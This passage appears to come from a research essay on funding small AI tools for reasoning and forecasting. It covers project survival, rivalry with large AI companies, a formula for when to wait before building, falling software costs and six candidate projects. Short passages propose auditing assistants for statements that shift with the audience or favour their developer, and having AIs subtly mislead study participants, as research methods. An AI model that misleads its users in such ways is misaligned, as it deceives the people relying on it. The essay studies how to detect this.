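|---|---|
| Still in development | 2 (Deep Future and Sentinel) |
| Partly overtaken by a larger company's product, with the builder still active | 1 (Young's note writer) |
| Known to have received a further grant | 0 |
| Known to have merged into something larger | 0 |
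| Known to have been abandoned | 0 |
| Untraced | 9 (all from the hackathon) |

The zeros are not evidence that these things never happened. Most of the hackathon prototypes have probably been abandoned, since people often build them just to try out an idea. Others may survive inside another product. For example, one of the retraction detector's builders worked at Elicit and could have reused the idea there without announcing it.

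Most of the fellowship's projects are missing from this sample. Someone answering for the foundation on Forethought's newsletter wrote that several were continuing, in several cases with the foundation's support, but did not name them. The three in the table are easy to follow because their builders write newsletters, so they are probably more active than average. Projects like OpenNoteNetwork, which produced AI fact-checks for X, are much harder to follow. Its makers described it as "an extremely BETA product" in an undated feedback form, which doesn't show whether they later closed it, renamed it or kept it running.

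### Deep Future

During the fellowship, Gordon Brander worked on Deep Future, an AI agent for scenario planning. Scenario planning means preparing for several possible futures instead of one. Someone who wants to know what cancer research will look like in ten years starts by listing the forces already changing it. They rank the forces by importance and uncertainty, then combine the most uncertain ones. If the two most uncertain forces are the cost of finding drugs and the size of public research budgets, each could go up or down, which gives four futures. The planner then looks for strategies that work in most of them and for early signs of which one is happening.

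Brander's agent guides a user through these steps with a memory system, a few tools and a library of prompts adapted from established methods. *Deep Future*, the post that introduced it, describes it as similar to Deep Research, but for strategic foresight. Brander hoped to cut an analysis that takes several days to about 15 minutes, but said the early results were worse than an experienced human facilitator's.

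The project was still going six months after the fellowship ended. On April 17, Sempere (2026), who had met Brander at the fellowship, recommended the app and mentioned a waiting list in *AI 2040, forecasting founders, capital allocation, the end of OpenPhilanthropy's forecasting programme*. In *Deep Future on the Orthogonal Bet*, a later post about a podcast interview, Brander described a product that tests a user's strategies against simulated futures.

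Deep Future's closest rival is the deep research mode of a general-purpose assistant. Brander quoted Anthropic's account of its research system to explain why an agent suits this kind of work, so in this case the idea moved from the large company to the small project. Anyone can paste a description of the scenario planning steps into ChatGPT and ask for a report. Deep Future may do better if it keeps watching the news for early signs, which Brander saw as a strength of AI agents. A fair test would give both tools the same ten questions and ask experienced planners to rate the reports without knowing which tool wrote them.

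### Young's note writer

After raters approved the bot's first note, Young hoped to raise money for an organisation that would improve the bot and persuade other social networks to adopt the Community Notes algorithm. In April 2026 Sempere still listed Young among the builders worth supporting, and suggested that readers introduce Young to the people working on community notes at Meta or TikTok. Young therefore seems to have still been planning to spread the algorithm, but the listing does not show that the organisation existed.

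X launched Collaborative Notes on February 5, 2026, about five months after it began allowing AI-written notes. When a contributor asks for a note, Grok drafts one and volunteers improve it through ratings and suggestions, according to Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026).

Other outside bots were also writing notes by then, so any unique contribution from Young's bot lasted months at most. Young had called the bot mediocre, and X was sending it only a small fraction of eligible posts. The funding may still have been worthwhile, because Young published the code and the full prompt, and learned things that could help if Meta or TikTok ever opens its system to outside bots. But a funder could have predicted the rival when the project started, because X owned the platform and the data, and its sister company made Grok.

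### Sentinel and a newsletter

Sempere runs Sentinel, a forecasting group whose work includes sifting posts from Reddit and X, and writes a newsletter about forecasting. Sentinel was still active in April 2026, but the fellowship may have contributed little to it, because Sempere had already built forecasting tools.

Sempere reported that a grant connected with the newsletter would not be renewed, and asked readers to buy subscriptions, partly to learn whether the newsletter was worth continuing. If enough readers subscribe, they would probably have paid for it without the grant. If it closes for lack of money, it depended on the grant, though its readers might find the same news elsewhere. This kind of evidence appears after the last grant payment, when few funders still follow the project.

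### What a survival count can show

At least three of the twelve projects were still active in some form in spring 2026, so the survival rate was between 25% and 100%. An exact rate would not be much more informative, because a project can survive on its founder's savings or close because a large company copied it well. Publicity also affects survival. Sempere argues that excitement about a project is partly self-fulfilling, and wrote the April list to help the projects on it succeed.

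Early closure is normal for prototypes, and funders who back risky ideas expect it. EA Funds describes its new fund as "tolerant of failure". But these funders need some large successes to justify the failures. *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, a forum post by someone who once ranked first on the prediction site Manifold, argues that forecasting has had its chance to prove its value. The post estimates that funders in the effective altruism movement have spent nearly $100 million on it, and finds no clear case in which forecasts demonstrably improved decisions. By contrast, animal charities can point to hundreds of millions of hens that are no longer in cages.

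The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, who declared an interest, replied that forecasting research had informed some very important decisions. Much of the evidence is confidential, and the institute has mostly shared it with its funders. The chief executive compared this work to that of think tanks, whose benefits are also spread too widely to measure easily. These reasons explain why the claim lacks public proof, but they aren't evidence for it. The funders who see the private cases have a reason to judge them generously, because they chose to make the grants. A researcher in the same discussion offered to describe confidential projects privately to an outside observer. If funders paid such an observer to examine randomly selected cases, outsiders would get a less flattering sample than the one grantees choose to present.

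Even a complete record of funded projects would need a comparison group to show whether the grants helped. Applicants who narrowly missed out would be the natural choice, as in Howell's study of energy start-ups. In an invented example, a funder backs 20 projects and tracks the next 20 applicants on its list. A year later, 10 of the funded projects and 6 of the others are still running. The difference is 20 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −10 to +50, so the grants may have had no effect. Detecting a difference of that size reliably would take about 90 projects in each group. Coefficient Giving's original budget would have paid for between 8 and 100 typical grants, so several funders would probably have to pool their records.

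Coefficient Giving's budget cut accidentally created a useful comparison. Some proposals that it would have funded under the original budget presumably got nothing. If the teams behind them built their tools anyway, the money was less necessary than it seemed. Coefficient Giving could email the teams to find out.

### What to write down before a grant

In its call for proposals, Coefficient Giving asked for nearly the right information. It sought work that AI companies "may not provide by default", and asked applicants how their approach differed from current practice and why they expected an advantage. It also made a useful prediction about what companies would do on their own. It expected them to reduce invented facts and citations, but not subtler faults that hardly hurt sales, such as mild flattery of the user.

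But the criteria did not include when the advantage would end. The funder thought frontier models might match superforecasters before 2030 even without special training. The Forecasting Research Institute reported likely parity in July 2026, five months after applications closed. A project with a two-year grant to build a more accurate forecaster could have lost most of its purpose in the first few months.

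Grantmakers at Coefficient Giving already make probabilistic predictions about how their grants will turn out. They would only need to add a few questions about rivals. This is how the record might look for a scenario planning tool, with invented answers:

| Question before the grant | Example answer | Later check |
|---|---|---|
| Which rival is most likely to match the tool? | ChatGPT's deep research, given the same steps | See which products former users chose |
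| When will it do so? | 30% within 6 months, 70% within 12, 100% within 24 | Run the same ten questions on each new release |
| What would users do without the tool? | Of 500 users, 200 have something as good and 300 don't | Ask at sign-up, then ask some to go without it for a month |
| What would the team do without the money? | Build it at weekends, six months later | Follow the teams that narrowly missed out |

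As a first estimate from these answers, if the rival matches the tool halfway through whichever period it falls in, the expected lead is 0.3 × 3 + 0.4 × 9 + 0.3 × 18, or about ten months. With 300 users who have no equal alternative, that is 3,000 user-months. A $100,000 grant would then cost about $33 per user-month, assuming a full lead throughout and no work at weekends. If the team would have released the same tool six months later without the grant, the grant buys only the first six months, or about 5.1 months on average after allowing for the chance that the rival arrives sooner. That is 1,530 user-months at about $65 each.

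The answers should come from before the launch, because hindsight changes them. Once ChatGPT has a feature, people remember it as inevitable, and a founder whose tool has failed may remember the rival as impossible to foresee. Users can also name their alternative more reliably when they sign up than after a year of using the tool. Young's doubt that the note writer would exist without its funders is useful to know, but Young expressed it while thanking them after the bot had succeeded. Applicants asked the same question on a form would still have a reason to exaggerate their need, so funders would have to check the answers against what rejected teams did.

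Records of the funded projects also need to remain available after the programme ends. Coefficient Giving plans to keep its Forecasting Fund's page online only until the end of 2026, but some projects from the fund's last call could run into 2028.

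## What to build, and whether to wait

When to start building a tool depends on how fast development costs are falling, as well as on when a rival is likely to match it. AI is making software cheaper to write, so a team that waits a year may be able to build the same tool for much less. Astronomers faced a similar choice about computers in the 1990s and worked out when it was better to wait.

### The waiting calculation

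At that time, the computing power that a given sum would buy doubled about every 18 months, a trend called Moore's law. A research group with money for one computer could buy it and start a long calculation, or wait for a faster one. Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues (1999), in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, showed that the group that waits sometimes finishes first. If N is the number of months the calculation would take on today's computer, and s is the number of months spent waiting, then

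time to finish = s + N × 2^(−s/18)

and the time is shortest when

s = 26 × ln(N ÷ 26)

The 26 in the formula is 18 ÷ ln 2, the number of months computers took to become about 2.7 times as fast. A calculation that takes less than 26 months should start immediately, because the formula gives a negative wait. One that takes 41.2 months should start after a year. A new computer would then finish it in 26 months, so the result would arrive after 38 months, about three months sooner than if the calculation had started immediately.

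The same formula works for a tool if we replace 18 with the number of months AI takes to halve the work of building it. If that takes six months, the threshold drops from 26 months to 8.7. Most small tools take less time than that to build, so their teams should start now. A software team can also switch to a better model partway through, while the astronomers had to keep the computer they bought. Starting early will therefore rarely make the team finish later, so the main reason to wait is to save money.

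The hypothetical literature tool from earlier would have 1,200 users with no equal alternative until the assistants match it in nine months. We assume it would cost $100,000 to build today and take almost no time to build. The table shows the value of the user-months minus the building cost, for two values of a user-month and two rates at which the cost falls.

| Launch | User-months | $20 each, cost halves yearly | $20 each, cost halves every 3 months | $10 each, cost halves yearly | $10 each, cost halves every 3 months |
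|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10,800 | $116,000 | $116,000 | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| After 3 months | 7,200 | $59,900 | $94,000 | −$12,100 | $22,000 |
| After 6 months | 3,600 | $1,300 | $47,000 | −$34,700 | $11,000 |

Waiting is worthwhile only in the last column, where the tool is barely worth its cost and the cost is falling very fast. If the cost halves every three months, the first month of waiting saves about $20,600 and loses 1,200 user-months, so waiting makes sense when a user-month is worth less than about $17. If the cost halves once a year, the threshold is below $5. The astronomers could wait because their answer would be worth the same whenever it arrived, but each month of delay makes the literature tool less valuable because the assistants will catch up on the same date whether or not the team has started.

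Waiting also relies on prices continuing to fall. *Simulations* (2012), an article about the pitfalls of computer simulation, describes the same waiting calculation and warns that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will eventually fail.

### How cheap code has become

The best evidence of falling costs comes from Bun, a program that runs JavaScript. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to translate its 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig into Rust. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that three engineers who knew the program well would have needed about a year. Claude finished in 11 days, using tokens that would have cost about $165,000 at API prices. If each engineer cost $250,000, Claude did the work for 22% of the price in 3% of the time.

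Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. For each file, one copy wrote the translation, two others looked for faults, and another fixed them. The reviewers saw the new code but not the author's reasoning, so they had less reason to accept it. Sumner read the output and, when the same mistake kept appearing, changed the instructions instead of correcting the code by hand.

The price has fallen since then. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) gives prices of $4 per million input tokens, $20 per million output tokens and $0.20 per million tokens that the model rereads from storage. At those prices, Sumner's tokens would cost about $52,000, a fall of more than two thirds in a little over four months. That is equivalent to halving in less than three months, the faster rate in the table. But this compares only one model from Anthropic's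 top tier with one newer model from the tier below, and it assumes that the newer model would need the same number of tokens. More than 90% of the tokens were rereads, whose price Anthropic has cut most, so other jobs may have become cheaper more slowly.

Bun was also unusually easy to copy. Sumner had already decided what the program should do, and its tests made more than a million checks that worked in any programming language. Claude could keep trying until the new version passed them. The new version still introduced 19 known faults, which the team later fixed. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. Most teams could not have done the same in May, because Sumner used a Claude model before its public release.

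For an epistemic tool, the equivalent of those tests is a set of questions with answers that people have checked. A rival needs this set to know whether its copy of a citation checker works. Once it has the set, it can have a model rewrite the copy until it scores as well as the original. The team should therefore spend more of its budget on the test set than on the code. Publishing both would give away most of the team's lead, but it would also let anyone offer the same help to more people.

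Sumner says the team would never have done the translation by hand and would have kept fixing the same kinds of bugs indefinitely. When code takes little work to write, teams can therefore also build useful software that nobody would otherwise have written, although their rivals can do the same.

### What a late start loses

Some parts of a project do not speed up when models improve. In the waiting formula, the halving time for such work is infinite, so every month of waiting delays the result by a month. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* gives two examples, a collection of human judgements about what wise decisions look like and a continuing record of researchers' internal discussions, which could later help to automate their kind of research. Those discussions can only be recorded as they happen.

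If a tool depends on expert judgements, a team can start collecting them now and leave most of the programming until later. If the judgements take six months to collect and the cost of programming halves every three months, code that would cost $100,000 today will cost $25,000 by the time they are ready. The team loses nothing by waiting if the tool would have been useless without the judgements. It will probably still need a rough version early on to find out which judgements to collect.

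Users also take time to find a tool, so a late launch loses more than the table shows. Where adoption is the main constraint, Forethought recommends getting early versions into use even if they are not yet very good, because people become familiar with them and builders learn from the response.

Forethought also thinks the order in which capabilities arrive may matter a great deal if progress is fast. On that view, society should pay for important epistemic tools before they become trivially cheap. This argument is strongest for tools that would help people handle a specific danger. It adds little to the case for tools that summarize research slightly better on everyday topics, such as creatine.

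### What better models won't supply

In Forethought's 2024 essay, Finnveden recommends projects that use computation instead of human knowledge and advises against those that richer organisations will do better. For example, a programmer building a forecasting tool might write down an expert's rules for estimating how often wars end within a year, but a better model may soon contain more knowledge than those rules. A method that uses computation would have some AIs write questions about tomorrow's newspaper, others forecast the answers, and a third group score the forecasts against the paper the next day. More computation produces more questions to learn from, so the method gets better as computers improve.

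Finnveden concedes that people who work on a project that soon becomes obsolete can still learn skills they use on later models. But an improvement that lasts for years is better than one that lasts for months, even for a team that mainly wants to demonstrate what is possible.

Forethought's 2026 piece expects three things to hold back epistemic tools once AI does most of the programming:

- Computing power, because AI researchers need it to run, to do experiments and perhaps to train specialised models. This favours frontier developers, governments and rich philanthropists. A small team might do more by persuading one of them to build a tool than by building it.
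- Adoption and trust, because a tool helps nobody if the people making the decisions ignore it.
- Ground truth, because developers cannot improve a tool much if they cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. People can judge the answers, but their time will become a larger share of the cost as everything else gets cheaper.

A small team is well placed to deal with the last two, at least where the work depends more on patience, independence or relationships than on money.

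### Trust lock-in

Trust lock-in, in which people keep relying on a tool that doesn't deserve their trust, could start if someone builds a tool that looks neutral but steers its users. Forethought thinks a mediocre early tool is perhaps the likelier cause, because its owner would profit if the tool recommended itself over its rivals.

This is a reason to start early, because a careful team could win that position before a careless one does. Forethought thinks it may be bad if the people most worried about lock-in hold back. Starting early is most urgent for tools that judge misinformation. Building a good one now takes editorial judgement and expert knowledge, which responsible organisations tend to have more of. If computing power can later replace these, propagandists could build such tools as easily as charities can.

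But an early tool can do harm if its builders overestimate its quality. Even a well-intentioned team that releases a fact-checker with a 20% error rate to be first may keep people from a better one for years.

The history of browsers suggests that lock-in is weaker than feared. Firefox took many users from Internet Explorer and then lost most of its share to Chrome. People left dominant products when something better appeared. However, users could see that Firefox blocked pop-up ads, whereas they usually can't see which of a fact-checker's verdicts are wrong. Lock-in is probably strongest where quality is hard to see, or where an institution has written a tool into its procedures.

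Forethought proposes letting outsiders inspect how tools work and measure how they behave, to settle disputes about which ones deserve trust. A small team could also compare its tool with each new assistant, publish the results even when it loses, and let users move their records to other products. A commercial company would find it hard to publish such comparisons, because it would sometimes be advertising a competitor.

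### Six candidates

The table applies these tests to six things a small team might build.

| Candidate | What more computation does | Would a large company build it anyway? | Scarce ingredient | When to start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research tool built from prompts | Replaces it | Yes, several have | Only the test questions | Rarely worth starting |
| Forecasting scaffold | Replaces any fixed version | Probably, and start-ups already do | Skill at updating it | Only for a new purpose |
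| Dataset of dated questions | Makes it more useful | Partly, but not for distant events | Elapsed time | Now |
| Independent audit of assistants' truthfulness | Makes it cheaper | Not independently | Trust and human judgement | Now, then at every release |
| Tool for one public institution | Improves it and its rivals | Probably not, if the institution is small | Adoption | Talks now, code later |
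| Help with questions that lack ground truth | Makes answers more convincing, perhaps not truer | Yes, but without a good test | Ground truth | Research now, wide release later |

Finnveden has another objection to the research tool. The 2024 essay gives automatically finding and combining medical trials as an example of work that is not ambitious enough, because a tool could do it perfectly without speeding up strategic thinking much. Elicit's main business is close to this. Elicit answers that the business will pay for work on policy, but it has not yet done so on any scale.

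A forecasting scaffold is perhaps 6 to 12 months ahead of a plain model, and a team can keep that lead only by updating the scaffold. Hobbyists have built good ones in less than 80 hours, so by the waiting formula a team should start immediately. But a new one would add little because many already exist. It might add more if the team used it on questions that nobody forecasts, such as the effects of a proposed local law.

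The dataset of dated questions would contain each question, the date it was asked, the evidence available then, people's forecasts and the eventual outcome. It could also help with what Finnveden calls past-casting, in which researchers train a model only on old data and test its predictions of later events. The main obstacle is working out when each document was written, because publishers update old articles, which can leak the answer. Finnveden suggests looking for a page in old copies of the web, checking its metadata or having a model estimate its date. Mistaking a new document for an old one can ruin the test, whereas the opposite mistake loses only a little data. One early forecasting system avoided the problem by reading only a few websites with reliable dates, so it missed most of the web.

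Successful past-casting would make part of the dataset less valuable. If a strong model had seen nothing written after 2019, researchers could use archives to write thousands of test questions about 2020. But they couldn't recover the forecasts people would have made in 2019 or the questions that worried them at the time. A team with a small budget should collect people's current forecasts and the questions that worry them, and leave automatically generated questions to others.

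For the audit, Finnveden suggests measuring what share of an assistant's statements are clearly true, debatable or clearly false, and whether the assistant contradicts itself when it talks to different audiences. An auditor could also compare its answers to similar questions, only some of which affect its developer's interests, and look for evasiveness or a change of tone. The most direct test is to have people discuss a topic with the assistant and then answer questions about it. If they do worse than people who didn't have the discussion, the assistant may be misleading them.

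Reading the answers would cost far more than generating them. An auditor could put 1,000 questions to Claude Sonnet 5.5 as five different kinds of user, such as a trade unionist and an employer. At 200 input tokens and 300 output tokens per answer, all 5,000 answers would cost about $17. Reading them at three minutes each would take 250 hours and cost $12,500 at $50 an hour. A model could pick out answers that seem to contradict one another so that people read only those, but that model would have to come from a different company. The audit's value would come from the judgement and reputation of the people who publish it, which the assistants' developers cannot supply for themselves.

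There is some evidence that general models do not yet fit the needs of a particular institution. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on everyday tasks from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including the two that scored highest on its general index of AI capabilities. Epoch is not a public body, and its standard may be unusually high. But a parliamentary library also has its own rules about sources, wording and confidentiality, which a model has to learn.

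Finnveden would like governments to have AI help with forecasting and analysis, but suspects that working with them involves so much friction that it is better to improve the tools elsewhere first. Finnveden held this view only weakly in 2024, and the fall in programming costs has since weakened the case for it. When code was expensive, a slow committee could use up a team's budget while the engineers waited. Now one person could spend a year learning how a parliamentary library works and have most of the software written in the final month. But the library's own staff might do the same with an AI agent, in which case an outside team would mainly contribute the idea, some tests and help with getting approval.

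### Questions that nobody can score

Models are weakest on questions that have no agreed way to check the answer, such as which research project is most worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can choose between proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, many of them in response to questions inferred from real proposals. Four researchers independently scored the proposals for each question, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

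There is little to check a model against, because the researchers often disagreed with each other. Before the discussions, they agreed about which proposal was better only 53% of the time, hardly more than by chance. After discussion, and counting only the scores that the researchers were confident about, agreement rose to 68%. The team then kept only the 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five. It estimates that an experienced researcher would agree with the recorded preference on these pairs 77% of the time.

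The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed in 60% of cases. Random guessing on 92 pairs would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of attempts, so even the best result is hard to tell apart from luck. Models near the top on other tests, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, also scored close to chance. This suggests that general progress has not yet helped much with this skill, but the test is too small to rank the models reliably.

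Both the researchers and the models may be capable of more than *TASTE* measured. A commenter on the forum version calculated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that Fable used very few tokens and could not search the web. Baig and colleagues found that Fable reached 69% on 74 pairs of proposals that answered different questions. When two proposals answered the same question, the models seemed to pay too much attention to how well each one fitted the question. The team thinks future models could close the gap.

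A nonprofit that sold help with such questions today could not show that its help was good. People are poor judges of whether an explanation has clarified something or only feels satisfying, so a tool trained on their approval could become more persuasive without becoming more accurate. Forethought worries that people may adopt this kind of tool too easily. It would be safer to start by studying how the tools fail and how to get better judgements from people. The discussion stage in *TASTE* is a small, reusable example of how to get better judgements.

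Finnveden suggests another approach, for forecasts more than a year ahead. Researchers could use questions that resolve within a year to find out which kinds of argument lead people to accurate answers, then apply what they learn to questions that nobody can check for decades. They would also have some AIs try to subtly mislead people. If people with AI advice failed to notice, they should not trust similar advice about the distant future. This approach takes money, volunteers and time, but it would still be useful after a new model came out.

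### Whether any niche is safe

Builders have been wrong before about which skills would remain human. Many people expected research taste, the judgement about which experiments to run, to be one of the last. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested part of it with eight open-ended problems in AI research. A model or a human expert designed a series of experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote the code. The score depended on how much computing power they needed to match the best expert attempt. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much, at about a thirtieth of the average cost of an expert's run. The interval around the computing power result is wide, from barely better than the expert to more than four times as efficient.

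*TasteVal* and *TASTE* seem to contradict each other because they measure different things. In Sherburn's *TasteVal*, the problem was fixed and the experiments produced a score, so a model could see whether its ideas worked. *TASTE* tested judgment about which problem or plan was worth the effort. Hall and Myers (2026) found a similar split in political science. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, likewise expects people to hand AI the tasks with an easily checked score and concentrate on deciding what to measure.

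A niche may therefore disappear soon after someone finds a way to score performance in it. A nonprofit that builds a good test of research judgement would help frontier developers train models for that skill, which would benefit others but could make the nonprofit's own advisory tool obsolete.

It is hard to estimate how long this takes. On Sherburn's measure of computing efficiency, the best models' performance has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Measured by the quality of their final results, it has doubled every 14.6 months throughout. A team whose niche depended on models being half as good as experts would have about three months before models matched experts on the first measure, and more than a year on the second.

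The dated questions and the independent audit are safer because they don't depend on models being bad at something. Even a very capable model first asked in 2028 cannot supply a forecast made in 2026, and a company cannot independently audit itself. Past-casting may still replace some of the dated questions, and an audit loses its value if the auditor comes to depend on a developer's money. A team can at least prevent that dependence by refusing the money.
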